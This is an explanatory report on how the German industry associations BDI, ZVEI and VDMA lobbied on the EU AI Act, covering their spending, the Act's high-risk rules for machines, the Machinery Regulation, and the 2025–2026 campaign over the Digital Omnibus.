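# How the German industry associations BDI, ZVEI and VDMA lobbied on the EU AI Act

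## The three associations and how the AI Act treats machines

Three German business associations have lobbied on the EU's AI Act since 2021: the Federation of German Industries (BDI), the electrical and digital industry's association (ZVEI) and the machinery makers' association (VDMA). The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, and leaves most other AI largely alone. The associations care mainly about AI in factories, machines and other industrial products.

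BDI, ZVEI and VDMA mainly complain that the AI Act adds requirements for machines that must already meet EU product-safety law before they can be sold. They call this double regulation, a term their critics dispute. The relevant part of the Act is fairly small and sets out when AI in a machine is high-risk and what the machine's maker must then do. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which gave the associations part of what they wanted.

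### Who the associations are

BDI is an umbrella organisation whose members are other associations, including VDMA and ZVEI. In its entry in the German lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), BDI claims to represent 38 sector associations with more than 100,000 companies and about eight million employees in Germany. The same entry gives a figure of only 32 members on 1 January 2026, with no explanation for the difference.

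VDMA represents makers of machinery and industrial plant. Its *Wirtschaftspolitische Positionen 2026* (2026) describes it as a platform for 35 specialist associations within mechanical engineering. ZVEI covers the electrical and digital industry, from microelectronics and cables to medical technology and household appliances. Its *Die deutsche Elektro- und Digitalindustrie* (2026) puts the industry's 2025 turnover at €226 billion, a tenth of all German industrial revenue, and its workforce in Germany at 877,000. Those figures include companies that are not ZVEI members.

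BDI therefore also represents machine makers that belong to VDMA, so a joint demand from the three associations comes from overlapping constituencies. Their leadership overlaps too. BDI's president, Peter Leibinger, chairs the supervisory board of the machine builder Trumpf. In August 2026, BDI's vice-presidents included VDMA's president, Bertram Kawlath, and Gunther Kegel, who had led ZVEI until that May.

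These three presidents were the associations' most prominent voices during the campaign to change the Act. Leibinger took over at the start of 2025 from Siegfried Russwurm, BDI's president from 2021 to 2024. BDI has since re-elected Leibinger for a second term from 1 January 2027. Kawlath succeeded Karl Haeusgen, VDMA's president since 2020, in autumn 2024. Valve World Expo's *New VDMA President comes from the valve industry* gives Kawlath's term as four years. Kegel led ZVEI from 2020 until 20 May 2026, when Daniel Hager of the electrical-installation company Hager replaced him, according to Hager Group's *Daniel Hager elected ZVEI President* (2026). Hager raised industrial AI on his first day, in ZVEI's *Daniel Hager is the association’s new president* (2026).

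The permanent staff changed less. Tanja Gönner, a former state minister in Baden-Württemberg, has run BDI's office since mid-November 2022, according to BDI's *Tanja Gönner*. At VDMA, Thilo Brodtmann became executive director and Hartmut Rauen his deputy on 1 February 2015, according to Foundry-Planet's *VDMA*. Rauen has also spoken for VDMA on AI. Wolfgang Weber has headed ZVEI's management since 2020. He is listed without a title among ZVEI's lobbyists in the July 2026 register entry.

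### Staff and money

German law requires organisations that lobby the Bundestag or the federal government to declare how much they spend on it. The table combines BDI's declaration for 2025 with those in the Lobbyregister entries for VDMA and ZVEI.

| Association | Members | Lobbying spending, 2025 | Lobbying staff (full-time equivalents) | People named as lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDI | 32 (1 January 2026) | €9.55–9.56 million | 38.75 | 132 |
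| ZVEI | 1,087 (1 June 2026) | €5.66–5.67 million | 23.19 | 57 |
| VDMA | 3,659 (31 December 2025) | €4.24–4.25 million | 15.35 | 116 |

Together that is about €19.5 million and 77 full-time posts. The long lists of names make the staff look larger than it is, because they include honorary officers and specialists who lobby only occasionally. VDMA's 116 people, for example, amount to about 15 full-time posts.

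BDI's lobbying spending rose by over a fifth in a year, from the 2024 figure of €7.81–7.82 million in an earlier Lobbyregister entry for BDI. VDMA's fell by about a tenth, from the €4.69–4.70 million in its own earlier Lobbyregister entry. BDI spent nearly a third of its 2025 income of €31.1 million on lobbying in Germany. VDMA (2026) reported an income of €87.4 million, of which about 5 percent went to lobbying.

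None of this shows how much the associations spent on the AI Act, because the register does not divide the money by legislative project. BDI declares 162 projects, VDMA 125 and ZVEI 103, on subjects ranging from truck lengths to electricity tax. VDMA has listed the AI Act as one of its projects since June 2024. Its statement in the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2026) is milder than the later campaign. In it, VDMA supports common EU rules and calls basic rules necessary to protect fundamental rights, but warns that the Act could unsettle smaller companies and slow the spread of AI.

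The German figures also exclude lobbying in Brussels, where the EU institutions wrote the Act. Organisations declare the yearly cost of their EU lobbying, as a range, in the EU Transparency Register. BDI (1771817758-48), ZVEI (94770746469-09) and VDMA (9765362691-45) all have entries. The two registers measure different activities, so the €19.5 million is not an estimate of what the associations spend lobbying on EU law.

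### When AI in a machine is high-risk

The European Commission's overview *AI Act* describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. Machine makers worry about the high-risk level. Under the law adopted in 2024, an AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

Article 6(2) classes an AI system as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and the management of workers. A factory's AI system can therefore be high-risk even if it does not control a dangerous machine, for instance if it evaluates forklift drivers. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk.

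Article 6(1) classifies an AI system as high-risk if two conditions both hold. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale.

Article 3(14) of the AI Act defines a "safety component" as a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. The second half of the definition is much broader, because it can cover parts that nobody designed to protect anyone.

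High-risk status brings seven technical requirements:

- Article 9: the maker must run a risk-management process throughout the system's life, finding foreseeable risks, reducing them and testing the result.
- Article 10: the data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.
- Article 11: the maker must draw up technical documentation before sale and keep it current.
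- Article 12: the system must log events automatically.
- Article 13: the buyer must receive instructions that explain what the system can do, how accurate it is and where it fails.
- Article 14: people must be able to supervise the system while it runs, and to override or stop it.
- Article 15: the system must be suitably accurate, robust and secure against cyberattack.

### Who checks, and against what

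Under EU law, a product must undergo a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements, before it goes on sale. For most machines the manufacturer does this alone, but some require a notified body, an independent organisation officially authorised to carry out such assessments.

In either case the work depends heavily on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. Authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows one meets the legal requirements it covers. An engineer cannot do much with a phrase like "appropriate level of accuracy" until a standard supplies test methods.

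Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, a machinery manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in the product law, which then also covers the AI requirements, so there is no second procedure. Article 8(2) lets the manufacturer include the AI testing and paperwork in what the product law already requires. Some product laws let a manufacturer do without a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards, but Article 43(3) preserves that option only if the manufacturer has also applied standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements.

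*Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus*, a question-and-answer paper ZVEI published in spring 2026, argues that this arrangement fails in practice because harmonised standards for AI were largely missing and many notified bodies were not yet authorised for the AI Act. ZVEI is an interested party, but it says the Commission acknowledges both shortages. The paper's description of the law is less reliable. It states that manufacturers must carry out two separate conformity assessments for one product, then concedes a page later that Articles 8(2) and 43(3) allow a combined procedure. "Double regulation" is accurate if it means two sets of partly overlapping requirements, but wrong as a description of the procedure the law prescribes for machines.

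### Section A and Section B

Annex I has two parts, and the associations' campaign came to focus on the division between them. In the 2024 text, Section A contains 12 product laws (ZVEI counts 13), including those on machinery, lifts, toys, radio equipment and medical devices. Section B contains eight, mostly on transport, including cars, tractors, aircraft, railways and ships' equipment.

The test for high-risk status is the same in both sections, since Article 6(1) applies to the whole annex, but the obligations that follow differ. If the product falls under a Section A law, the high-risk rules bind its maker directly. These rules include Articles 9 to 15 and organisational duties such as running a quality-management system and monitoring the product after sale. The 2024 text set 2 August 2027 as the starting date for the high-risk rules on products.

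If the product falls under a Section B law, Article 2(2) removes nearly all of that. Only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112, on reviews of the Act, still apply, plus Article 57, on supervised test environments, once the AI requirements have been added to the product law. Articles 102 to 109 are the most important of these. They amend the Section B laws so that the Commission must take the AI Act's technical requirements into account when it later adopts detailed rules on AI safety components under those laws. It will often adopt these rules by delegated act, a binding rule that the Commission adopts under powers in a law and that Parliament or Council can block.

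So a Section B manufacturer has no AI requirements to meet under this mechanism until the Commission writes some. "Take into account" gives the Commission more discretion than "apply" would. The phrase covers only the technical requirements, and nothing in Articles 102 to 109 requires the Commission to carry over the organisational duties. ZVEI's paper presents Section B as a different path to the same level of protection. That may prove true for a given product, but it depends on rules that the 2024 text leaves for later.

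### One truck, two AI systems

One example is an electric forklift that goes on sale in late 2027, assuming the 2024 text had not been changed. It has a camera system that brakes when it recognises people in the truck's path, and a program that uses vibration and motor data to predict when a bearing will need replacing.

A forklift is a machine, so it falls under Section A. That section still names the old Machinery Directive, but the reference carries over to its successor, the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027.

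The braking system has a safety function, so it meets the first condition of Article 6(1). The second condition depends on the Machinery Regulation's Annex I, which is separate from the AI Act's Annex I. Part A lists the products that always need a notified body, including safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. If the braking AI fits that description, it is high-risk.

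It is unclear whether the forklift's braking AI fits, because the Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A system that keeps learning in the warehouse surely qualifies. But the manufacturer may well train the network once and freeze it before shipping. If "self-evolving" excludes frozen networks, the forklift needs no notified body, the second condition is not met, and the braking AI is not high-risk, even though it does the same job as a system that keeps learning and can injure the same people.

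The maintenance program does not normally meet the first condition, because it protects nobody and the truck just stops working if it misses a worn bearing. But if the maker relies on it to catch wear in the brakes or the lifting chain, a missed warning could endanger someone, and the program could then meet the wider half of the definition. Even then, the product law would also have to require an outside assessment. The table shows the maintenance program in its ordinary use and treats the braking AI as self-evolving.

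| | AI that detects people and brakes | AI that predicts maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Status under the AI Act | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| Check under the Machinery Regulation | A notified body assesses the AI system; the maker assesses the rest of the truck | The maker assesses the truck |
| Check under the AI Act | Articles 9 to 15, as part of the notified body's assessment | None |
| Other AI Act duties of the maker | Quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale, reporting serious incidents | General duty to ensure that staff understand AI (Article 4) |

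The maker can choose how to involve the notified body. The body can examine a specimen of the design, and the maker then checks its own production against that specimen. Alternatively, the body can approve and audit the maker's whole quality system, or verify each truck individually. The AI Act allows one set of technical documents and one declaration of conformity to cover both laws.

The Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to check this truck's braking AI whether or not standards exist, so ZVEI's argument that missing standards push manufacturers into outside checks has little relevance here. The argument is stronger for radio equipment, where manufacturers can often assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. The shortage of authorised notified bodies, however, would directly affect the forklift maker.

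A similar system in a car, one that detects pedestrians and brakes, is also high-risk under Article 6(1), because it is a safety component and an outside authority must approve the car. But cars are in Section B, so the carmaker has to satisfy vehicle-approval law, and Articles 9 to 15 apply to the carmaker only when, and as far as, the Commission writes them into that law.

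## 2021 to autumn 2025: narrowing the draft, then asking for changes to the law

The European Commission presented its draft of the AI Act on 21 April 2021. BDI, ZVEI and VDMA accepted that the EU should regulate AI but thought the draft would treat too much industrial software as high-risk. They spent the next three years trying to narrow the text. Once the law was in force, ZVEI and BDI asked the EU to take industrial products out of it.

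### First reactions

BDI welcomed the risk-based approach in *EU rules for artificial intelligence* (2021) but said the definition of high-risk uses was too broad and would deter small companies and start-ups from developing industrial AI. By November, in *Proposal for a Regulation on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), it saw "considerable need for improvement" in many areas.

VDMA's factsheet of 1 September 2021, *Vorschlag für ein EU-KI-Gesetz*, was subtitled "Weniger wäre mehr" (less would be more). VDMA backed common EU rules and agreed with principles such as good data management, but it objected to lawmakers fixing the level of risk in advance. It cited the high-risk label for AI in machines as an example of excess. It wanted more room for case-by-case risk analysis, which machine makers already carry out under product-safety law.

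ZVEI went through the draft article by article and proposed replacement wording. The draft required data sets to be "free of errors and complete". ZVEI (2021) called this unachievable and added that developers sometimes need faulty data for testing. It also objected that the article on risk management did not specify which risks it covered, so a maker might have to analyse financial risks. It doubted that a component supplier could monitor an AI system after sale without access to data from the finished product.

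ZVEI's most important edit for machine makers was to the definition of "safety component". The draft covered any part that had a safety function or whose malfunction endangered people or property, and this broad definition later became law. ZVEI wanted to replace "or" between the two conditions with "so that" and to delete "property". A part would then count only if it had a safety function and its malfunction endangered people. ZVEI argued that without these changes, simple programs for quality control and predictive maintenance would become high-risk. That overstated the danger, because the draft also required the product to need an outside assessment, and most machines do not. But ZVEI was right that machinery law used a narrower definition, which did not mention property.

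### The Machinery Regulation

Machinery law determines which machines need an outside assessment, so changing it could also limit the reach of the AI Act. The Commission had proposed a new Machinery Regulation alongside the AI Act, as Technology's Legal Edge's *The interplay between the new Machinery Regulation and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains. The draft listed 25 categories of "high-risk machinery products" and required assessment by a notified body for all of them. Categories 24 and 25 covered software with safety functions, including AI, and machines with such AI built in.

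VDMA's robotics division attacked both drafts together with the International Federation of Robotics, EUnited Robotics and REInvest Robotics. Robotics and Automation News' *Proposed new European laws will cause 'severe damage' to industry* introduces them as four influential voices, but they were not entirely separate, since Patrick Schwarzkopf managed the VDMA division and was also a director of EUnited Robotics. They wanted to let manufacturers declare conformity themselves under both laws and to limit the AI Act to "essential human rights risks". This limit would have left machine safety to machinery law alone, which is close to what ZVEI and BDI demanded in 2025.

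Parliament and Council adopted the Machinery Regulation in June 2023. According to industriAll Europe, the federation of European industrial trade unions, lawmakers had cut the categories subject to outside assessment from 25 to six and dropped the term "high-risk machinery" under pressure from industry.

The legislative texts confirm both changes, but the 19 other categories did not vanish. They moved to Part B of the Regulation's Annex I, which includes circular saws, presses and the logic units that control safety functions. Their makers can do without a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The six categories in Part A always need one:

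- removable mechanical transmission devices
- guards for those devices
- lifts for servicing vehicles
- portable cartridge-operated fixing tools and other impact machinery
- safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning
- machines with such self-evolving systems built in, for those systems only

Six is far fewer than in the Commission's draft, so IndustriAll Europe describes the negotiations correctly. The result was still stricter than the old Machinery Directive, which listed 23 sensitive categories but let makers assess all of them without outside help if they followed the right standards.

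Two of the six categories in the Regulation cover only machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", whereas the draft covered AI with safety functions in general. In February 2023, after Parliament and Council had politically agreed on the machinery text but before they formally adopted it, twelve European industry federations asked for a similar limit in the AI Act. *Industry calls on the EU legislators to respect NLF principles* (2023) recommends restricting the high-risk rules for products to those with "evolving behaviour". EUnited signed the paper, but BDI, ZVEI and VDMA did not sign it in their own names.

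The AI Act never adopted that limit, but machine makers got much of its benefit anyway. Article 6(1) depends on whether the product law requires an outside assessment, so the narrow wording in the Machinery Regulation also narrows the AI Act's reach. The extent of the narrowing depends on how the undefined term "self-evolving" is interpreted.

It is harder to tell how much the lobbyists influenced this. The robotics associations pointed out that a draft report from Parliament's internal market committee already favoured self-declaration, so their appeal may have helped but did not prompt the committee's initial position. They did not get self-declaration for machine learning, which mattered most to them.

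### What counts as AI

The 2021 draft defined AI by a list of techniques that included logic- and knowledge-based approaches and statistical methods as well as machine learning. ZVEI usually objected by citing the programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches motors or valves according to a program an engineer has written. Factories have used these controllers for decades, and they do not learn in operation. In *AI-Act: Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz* (14 June 2023), ZVEI warned that the law would cover them and said that existing product law already regulated them sufficiently.

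This was a reasonable worry. Safety logic units were among the 25 categories in the machinery draft, so an ordinary controller with a safety function could have counted as AI, as a safety component and as a product needing outside assessment. Together, these would have made it high-risk AI.

However, ZVEI asked for a narrower definition than it needed to exclude the controller. Excluding software that follows rules written by people would have been enough. ZVEI wanted the definition to centre on machine learning, especially systems that keep learning in use, and complained that neither Parliament's text nor the Council's referred to this. Most neural networks in machines do not keep learning in use, because the manufacturer fixes them before sale.

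In September 2023 BDI similarly asked for a narrow definition of AI, as a machine-based system "with learning capability" and elements of autonomy. The 2024 text did not adopt this definition. Under Article 3(1), an AI system infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, and it "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", the law also covers networks that stay fixed after deployment. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people, so traditional controllers should fall outside the law.

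Neither association regarded the definition of AI as settled. BDI had warned in 2023 that limits placed in a recital are not binding. ZVEI complained in June 2025, in *Verschlankung des AI Acts*, that the Commission's guidelines on the definition were still too vague for industry because the term "inference" might cover mathematical optimisation, which the guidelines were supposed to exclude. In February 2026, in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, BDI was still asking the EU to make adaptivity an essential feature of AI.

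BDI's demand would affect far more than old controllers. Recital 12 explains adaptiveness as self-learning that lets a system change while in use. If the legal definition of AI required this, it would exclude a fixed neural network that recognises people and stops a forklift, as well as one that ranks job applicants.

### Which product AI is high-risk

The other main demand of 2023 concerned Article 6(1). ZVEI wanted AI in a product to be high-risk only if it directly influences the safety-relevant elements that are the reason the product needs an outside assessment. Three months later, BDI made the same demand in almost the same words in *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023).

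Suppose an oven has a Wi-Fi connection and an AI system that prevents overheating. The Wi-Fi brings the oven under the law on radio equipment, which may require an outside assessment of how the oven uses the radio spectrum. If it does, the oven meets both conditions of Article 6(1), because the AI is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment, even though that assessment has nothing to do with overheating. ZVEI noticed this mismatch in 2021 and asked the EU to remove the radio law from the list. The 2023 wording would have solved the problem more generally.

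It would also have opened a new dispute over the word "direct". In many machines, a neural network only detects a person, and a conventional controller then applies the brakes. A manufacturer could argue that the network affects safety only indirectly.

ZVEI backed its complaint about uncertainty with a study by the Initiative for Applied Artificial Intelligence. It classed 18 percent of the AI applications it examined as high-risk and found the status of another 40 percent unclear. The Commission had expected 5 to 15 percent to be high-risk. The study covered companies' use of AI in general, so it gives no figure for machines.

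BDI wrote its paper for the trilogue, the final negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission. It assumed that only points already raised by one of the three institutions had a chance of being adopted, so it mostly compared their texts and left out its other wishes. It generally preferred the Commission's or the Council's version where Parliament had added duties for manufacturers. It tended to prefer Parliament's version where that text took account of companies' existing systems or spread duties along the supply chain.

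BDI found the Council's criteria the clearest for deciding when the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, were high-risk. It liked the Council's exemption for AI that plays a purely accessory role in a decision. It welcomed Parliament's idea of tying high risk to the significance of the harm, but wanted guidelines to explain what "significant risk" means for factories. It rejected Parliament's plan to make providers notify a regulator and wait for its view before treating a listed system as not high-risk.

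The table compares BDI's preferences with the law of 2024. Article numbers are those of the drafts.

| Subject | Text BDI preferred in 2023 | What the 2024 law provides |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI (Article 3) | Council or Parliament, with the Council's "elements" of autonomy | "Varying levels of autonomy"; learning in use is optional |
| AI in products (Article 6(1)) | Commission or Parliament, with a "direct influence" condition | No such condition |
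| Listed uses (Annex III) | Council's criteria, with parts of Parliament's | Exemption for systems without significant risk; the provider documents its reasons and registers the system, without waiting for a regulator |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Parliament, without the added duties on fundamental rights | Covers health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Data (Article 10) | Commission or Council, so that providers may use sensitive data to find bias | Allows this under strict conditions |
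| Automatic records (Article 12) | Commission or Council, without Parliament's energy records | No energy records |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Parliament or Council | Oversight in proportion to risk, autonomy and context |
| Fundamental-rights assessment by users (Article 29a) | None | Mainly for public bodies, providers of public services, credit scoring and some insurance |
| Foundation models, the large models behind chatbots (Article 28b) | None | Separate duties for their providers, including a public summary of training content |
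| Start of application (Article 85) | Council: at least 36 months | 36 months for AI in products, 24 for listed uses |

BDI did fairly well on the general duties and on timing, but neither BDI nor ZVEI got anything it wanted on Article 6(1), the provision that mattered most to machine makers. The lawyers Ahmadi and Haas (2026) still described the test for machines and robots in the form the Commission had drafted.

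ZVEI's 2021 requests were also only partly met. The final text requires error-free data only "to the best extent possible", and it specifies the risks a manufacturer must analyse. But the definition of a safety component still refers to property and still contains the word "or", and the law on radio equipment stayed on the list. The quality-management duty also remained, although companies may build it into a system that product law already requires.

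### From the vote in Berlin to the call for amendment

In January 2024 it was unclear whether the German government would support the finished text. KI Bundesverband, which represents AI companies, also criticised the text's definition of AI. But it asked whether the Act's failure might do more damage, since elections and a new Commission could leave companies uncertain for months (KI Bundesverband, 2024).

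When the government announced that it would agree, ZVEI's managing director, Wolfgang Weber, called the Act "not yet a big success". He said in ZVEI's statement that the high-risk criteria were too imprecise and might catch even simple controls for household appliances. Ordinary electric appliances fall under none of the product laws the Act lists, so the warning applied mainly to appliances with a radio connection. Weber asked for quick clarification but did not call for Germany to vote against the Act. On 2 February, the day of the vote, the Social Democrats Marvi and Zorn (2024) welcomed the government's decision in *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act* as a commitment to trustworthy AI.

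For a while ZVEI worked within the law as it stood. In June 2024 it used its entry in the German lobby register, *Innovationsfreundliche Umsetzung des AI Acts* (2024), to ask for uniform procedures, clear definitions and clear responsibilities, but not for an amendment. That September, ZVEI (2024) published a catalogue of inconsistencies between EU digital laws. The worst category was contradiction, where a company cannot obey one law without breaking another. Much of what the associations call double regulation is not contradiction in this sense, because a company can comply with both laws.

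VDMA sent a six-page paper on the AI Act to members of the Bundestag on 13 March 2025, less than three weeks after the federal election. VDMA's register entry lists the paper as SG2503280104. In the accompanying project description, VDMA supports common EU rules and does not ask for changes to the law. That spring, commenting on the EU's action plan for AI, VDMA warned that small-scale regulation must not hinder industrial AI.

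In *Streamlining the AI Act*, published on 19 June 2025, ZVEI explicitly demanded that the EU amend the Act. The full German paper proposed removing all products under the Section A laws from the Act. Lawmakers could then add AI requirements to each product law where necessary, but without going beyond the AI Act. Alternatively, ZVEI suggested moving the Section A laws into Section B, where most of the Act does not apply directly.

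ZVEI's first option set a maximum for the new requirements but no minimum, so a product law could contain none of them. The other option, Section B, at least obliges the Commission to take the AI Act's technical requirements into account when it writes detailed rules.

ZVEI justified the change partly with the old problem of definitions. The same part could be a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation, which covers only parts that have a safety function, endanger people if they fail and are sold separately. ZVEI also complained about slow official guidance. In July 2024 the Commission had proposed an explanation of how the Act fits with radio law, but almost a year later it was still unfinished. A draft on medical devices contained about 40 questions, and ZVEI said even those did not cover every open point.

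These are good reasons to align definitions and publish guidance, but they do not by themselves show that products should be removed from the Act. ZVEI's case for removal relied on a broader claim, that product law already protects health and safety "with or without AI". This is partly true of machines. The Machinery Regulation has rules for self-evolving systems and requires some safety software to record its decisions, but it has no requirement on the quality of training data comparable to Article 10 of the AI Act.

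In *Potenzial Industrieller KI entfesseln, Doppelregulierung abbauen*, dated 21 July 2025, ZVEI dropped the alternative and asked only for the removal of all products under Annex I. Ten days later it registered a new lobbying project, *Rahmenbedingungen für Industrial AI verbessern* (2025), with the same demand for products already subject to EU product rules. BDI also called for the exclusion of Annex I in *Simplifying the EU’s Digital Rulebook*, which it wrote before the Commission presented its digital reform package in November.

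Both associations also wanted later deadlines. ZVEI asked for deadlines 24 months after publication of the harmonised standards, which it expected to arrive about two years late. If the deadlines stayed, it wanted manufacturers to be allowed to assess their own products until the standards arrived. BDI wanted at least 24 extra months for the high-risk rules.

### The German implementing law

Germany also needed a national law to decide who would enforce the Act. In *Aus Fehlern lernen*, a paper of 14 May 2024, ZVEI asked for one central AI office, perhaps at the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy and telecoms networks. It pointed to data protection, where authorities in the German states interpret the same EU law differently. ZVEI wanted the central office to settle such disagreements, and the authorities that already check products on the market to keep doing so.

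The digital ministry's 2025 draft largely matched this. It gave the main role to the Bundesnetzagentur and left products under existing EU rules with the authorities that already supervised them. ZVEI welcomed this "hybrid" model on 10 October in *Nationale Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung*, because a machine maker would keep a single point of contact. Its requests included legally binding decisions from the official test environments for AI and financial help for small companies that pay for outside assessments. It also criticised the draft for setting no binding timetable for getting notified bodies in place.

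In comments filed in December 2025, BDI asked for lean enforcement and early involvement of industry, and complained that competing activities by different ministries were hindering clear responsibilities. It repeated the complaint almost word for word in March 2026, after the government adopted its version of the bill.

ZVEI did not object to the German draft as a way of applying the Act, but said that no national law could fix how the Act interacts with product law. It asked the Commission to do this in the planned "Digital Omnibus" and again called removing Section A products a suitable solution.

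## November 2025 to April 2026: the campaign for delay and for a single set of product rules

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. ZVEI and BDI had asked the Commission to take industrial products out of the Act, but the proposal mainly offered more time to comply. Over the next five months the associations lobbied Parliament and the member states to go further.

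### The Commission's proposal

According to a summary by the Council of the European Union, the Commission argued for delay because member states were late in naming authorities and assessment bodies, and because harmonised standards for the high-risk requirements were missing.

The proposal therefore tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support tools. The Commission would decide when these were ready, and the rules would start some months later. According to a presentation from the Council of the European Union, without such a decision the rules would start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

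The Commission also wanted to extend some relief for small companies to slightly larger ones. It did not propose moving machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where most of the Act does not apply directly. But in December it proposed that move for medical devices in a separate health package, as noted in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) by DIGITALEUROPE, the digital industry's European association. ZVEI later cited this as proof that the Commission itself doubted the existing system.

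### BDI's answer

BDI (2026) replied on 23 February with an 11-page paper. It sent the paper to members of the Bundestag and to the federal ministries for labour, digital affairs and the economy, according to the Lobbyregister's *Weiterentwicklung des Rechtsrahmens im Bereich Künstliche Intelligenz (AI Act)* (2026).

BDI first asked for a separate, fast vote on the dates, because it did not expect the EU to adopt the whole package before August 2026. There was a precedent from 2025, when the Commission split a delay from its other changes to sustainability reporting and Parliament approved the delay within about two months. A separate vote would also have let the two sides argue about product rules without a deadline.

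BDI wanted a fixed 24-month delay for all high-risk rules and for the fines. Counted from the original dates, this delay would have moved the start to August 2028 for listed uses and August 2029 for products, eight and twelve months later than the latest dates the Commission had proposed. BDI argued that companies would depend on up to 35 harmonised standards and that implementing even one typically takes at least 12 months. The Commission's proposal allowed only six months between the completion of the standards and the start of the rules for listed uses.

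If BDI's figure of 12 months is right, six months are too few. But BDI gave no source for the figure, and it does not justify 24 months. Few companies would need all 35 standards, and a company can work on several at once. The argument is also a better case for a deadline that moves with the standards than for the fixed one BDI wanted, because companies would again have too little time if the standards were delayed further. ZVEI's 2025 request for 24 months after publication of the standards avoided this problem.

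BDI objected that the Commission could "unilaterally trigger delays", but a Commission decision would have had the opposite effect, starting the rules before the latest dates allowed. BDI's wish for predictable dates was widely shared. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) shows that Denmark and Ireland also asked for fixed dates.

BDI's most far-reaching demand was to merge Sections A and B and treat every product law as those in Section B are treated. It added that sector rules must never go beyond the AI Act, which, like ZVEI's 2025 proposal, set a maximum for the new requirements but no minimum. BDI argued that notified bodies for cars, machinery and medical devices were already at capacity, but cars are a poor example because they had always been in Section B.

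BDI also wanted to delete Article 27, which requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, arguing that it covers "practically the same concerns" as the data-protection impact assessment. Article 27 binds only certain users of AI, mainly public bodies, although BDI wrote that it binds providers. Those users can build on a data-protection assessment they have already done. Deleting the article would therefore have done almost nothing for machine makers.

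### Does the Act regulate products twice?

The argument for the merger is that products are regulated twice. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* points out, however, that Section A already provides for one combined assessment. ZVEI argued in its question-and-answer paper of 30 April that Articles 8(2) and 43(3), which allow this, do not remove the overlap in content, because the AI requirements apply even where product law has comparable ones. It also cited shortages of authorised notified bodies and harmonised standards.

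The two shortages support a delay more strongly than a merger, because a merger would not itself produce a single standard. The Commission would first have to write AI requirements for each sector. ZVEI answered that the Commission could do this by delegated act, which would be faster than new legislation, and that the existing system was stuck anyway.

ZVEI's claim that the rules overlap in content is better supported. The Council presidency opposed the merger but accepted that companies were too unsure how to combine the procedures to rely on them. The amount of overlap depends on the product. According to DIGITALEUROPE (2026), TÜV AI.Lab, which belongs to German testing companies, found that 11 of the 12 Section A laws contain no AI-specific requirements. General duties such as risk assessment and documentation can still overlap, but the AI Act's rules on training data, for instance, would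 duplicate little in those laws.

Critics concluded from the TÜV finding that, if the product laws have no AI requirements, moving them to Section B exempts their products until the Commission writes some. They called this a "sector exit". Testing companies have an interest too, because they earn money from assessments, but CADE's *New DIGITALEUROPE paper responds to criticism of AI Act Annex I changes* reports that trade unions, civil society groups and parts of the Commission also objected.

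ZVEI said the criticism was a misunderstanding, because the proposal would change only how the duties were imposed. It said the Section B approach already worked for vehicles and aircraft, but it did not name any AI requirement that the Commission had adopted for either.

The best evidence in ZVEI's paper concerns medical devices. Medical law weighs a device's benefits against its risks, while the AI Act, in ZVEI's reading, requires the manufacturer to minimise risk. The two laws also treat substantial changes to a product differently. A manufacturer cannot resolve these possible conflicts by filing one set of documents for both laws. The paper gives no comparable conflict for machines.

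### The cost figures

ZVEI's most prominent figure is €319,000, which it calls the Commission's estimate of the maximum extra cost for a single high-risk AI product. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) traces the figure to the Commission's original impact assessment, which used a 2021 baseline. There it is the most that a small or medium-sized company might pay at the start, followed by up to €150,000 a year. The estimate therefore predates the final law. It is also doubtful as a cost per product, because a company can reuse the quality-management system it sets up for its first high-risk product.

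The same statement cites a higher figure, €600,000, from a 2025 study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel. That figure adds compliance staff at about €100,000 a year, more than €200,000 for outside certification, and 10 to 20 percent of managers' time. A forklift maker whose braking AI needs a notified body under the Machinery Regulation would have to pay for much of that certification even without the AI Act.

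ZVEI also quotes a lower estimate, again crediting the Commission, of €23,850 to €40,400 for a company that can reuse existing systems, such as its risk management. That is at most about an eighth of €319,000. ZVEI thinks the real costs are higher. But its main argument is that product law already makes manufacturers control risks and document their work. If so, most of them have systems to reuse, and the lower range fits them better. ZVEI does have a point about small production runs, since €40,400 spread over 20 machines adds about €2,000 to the cost of each.

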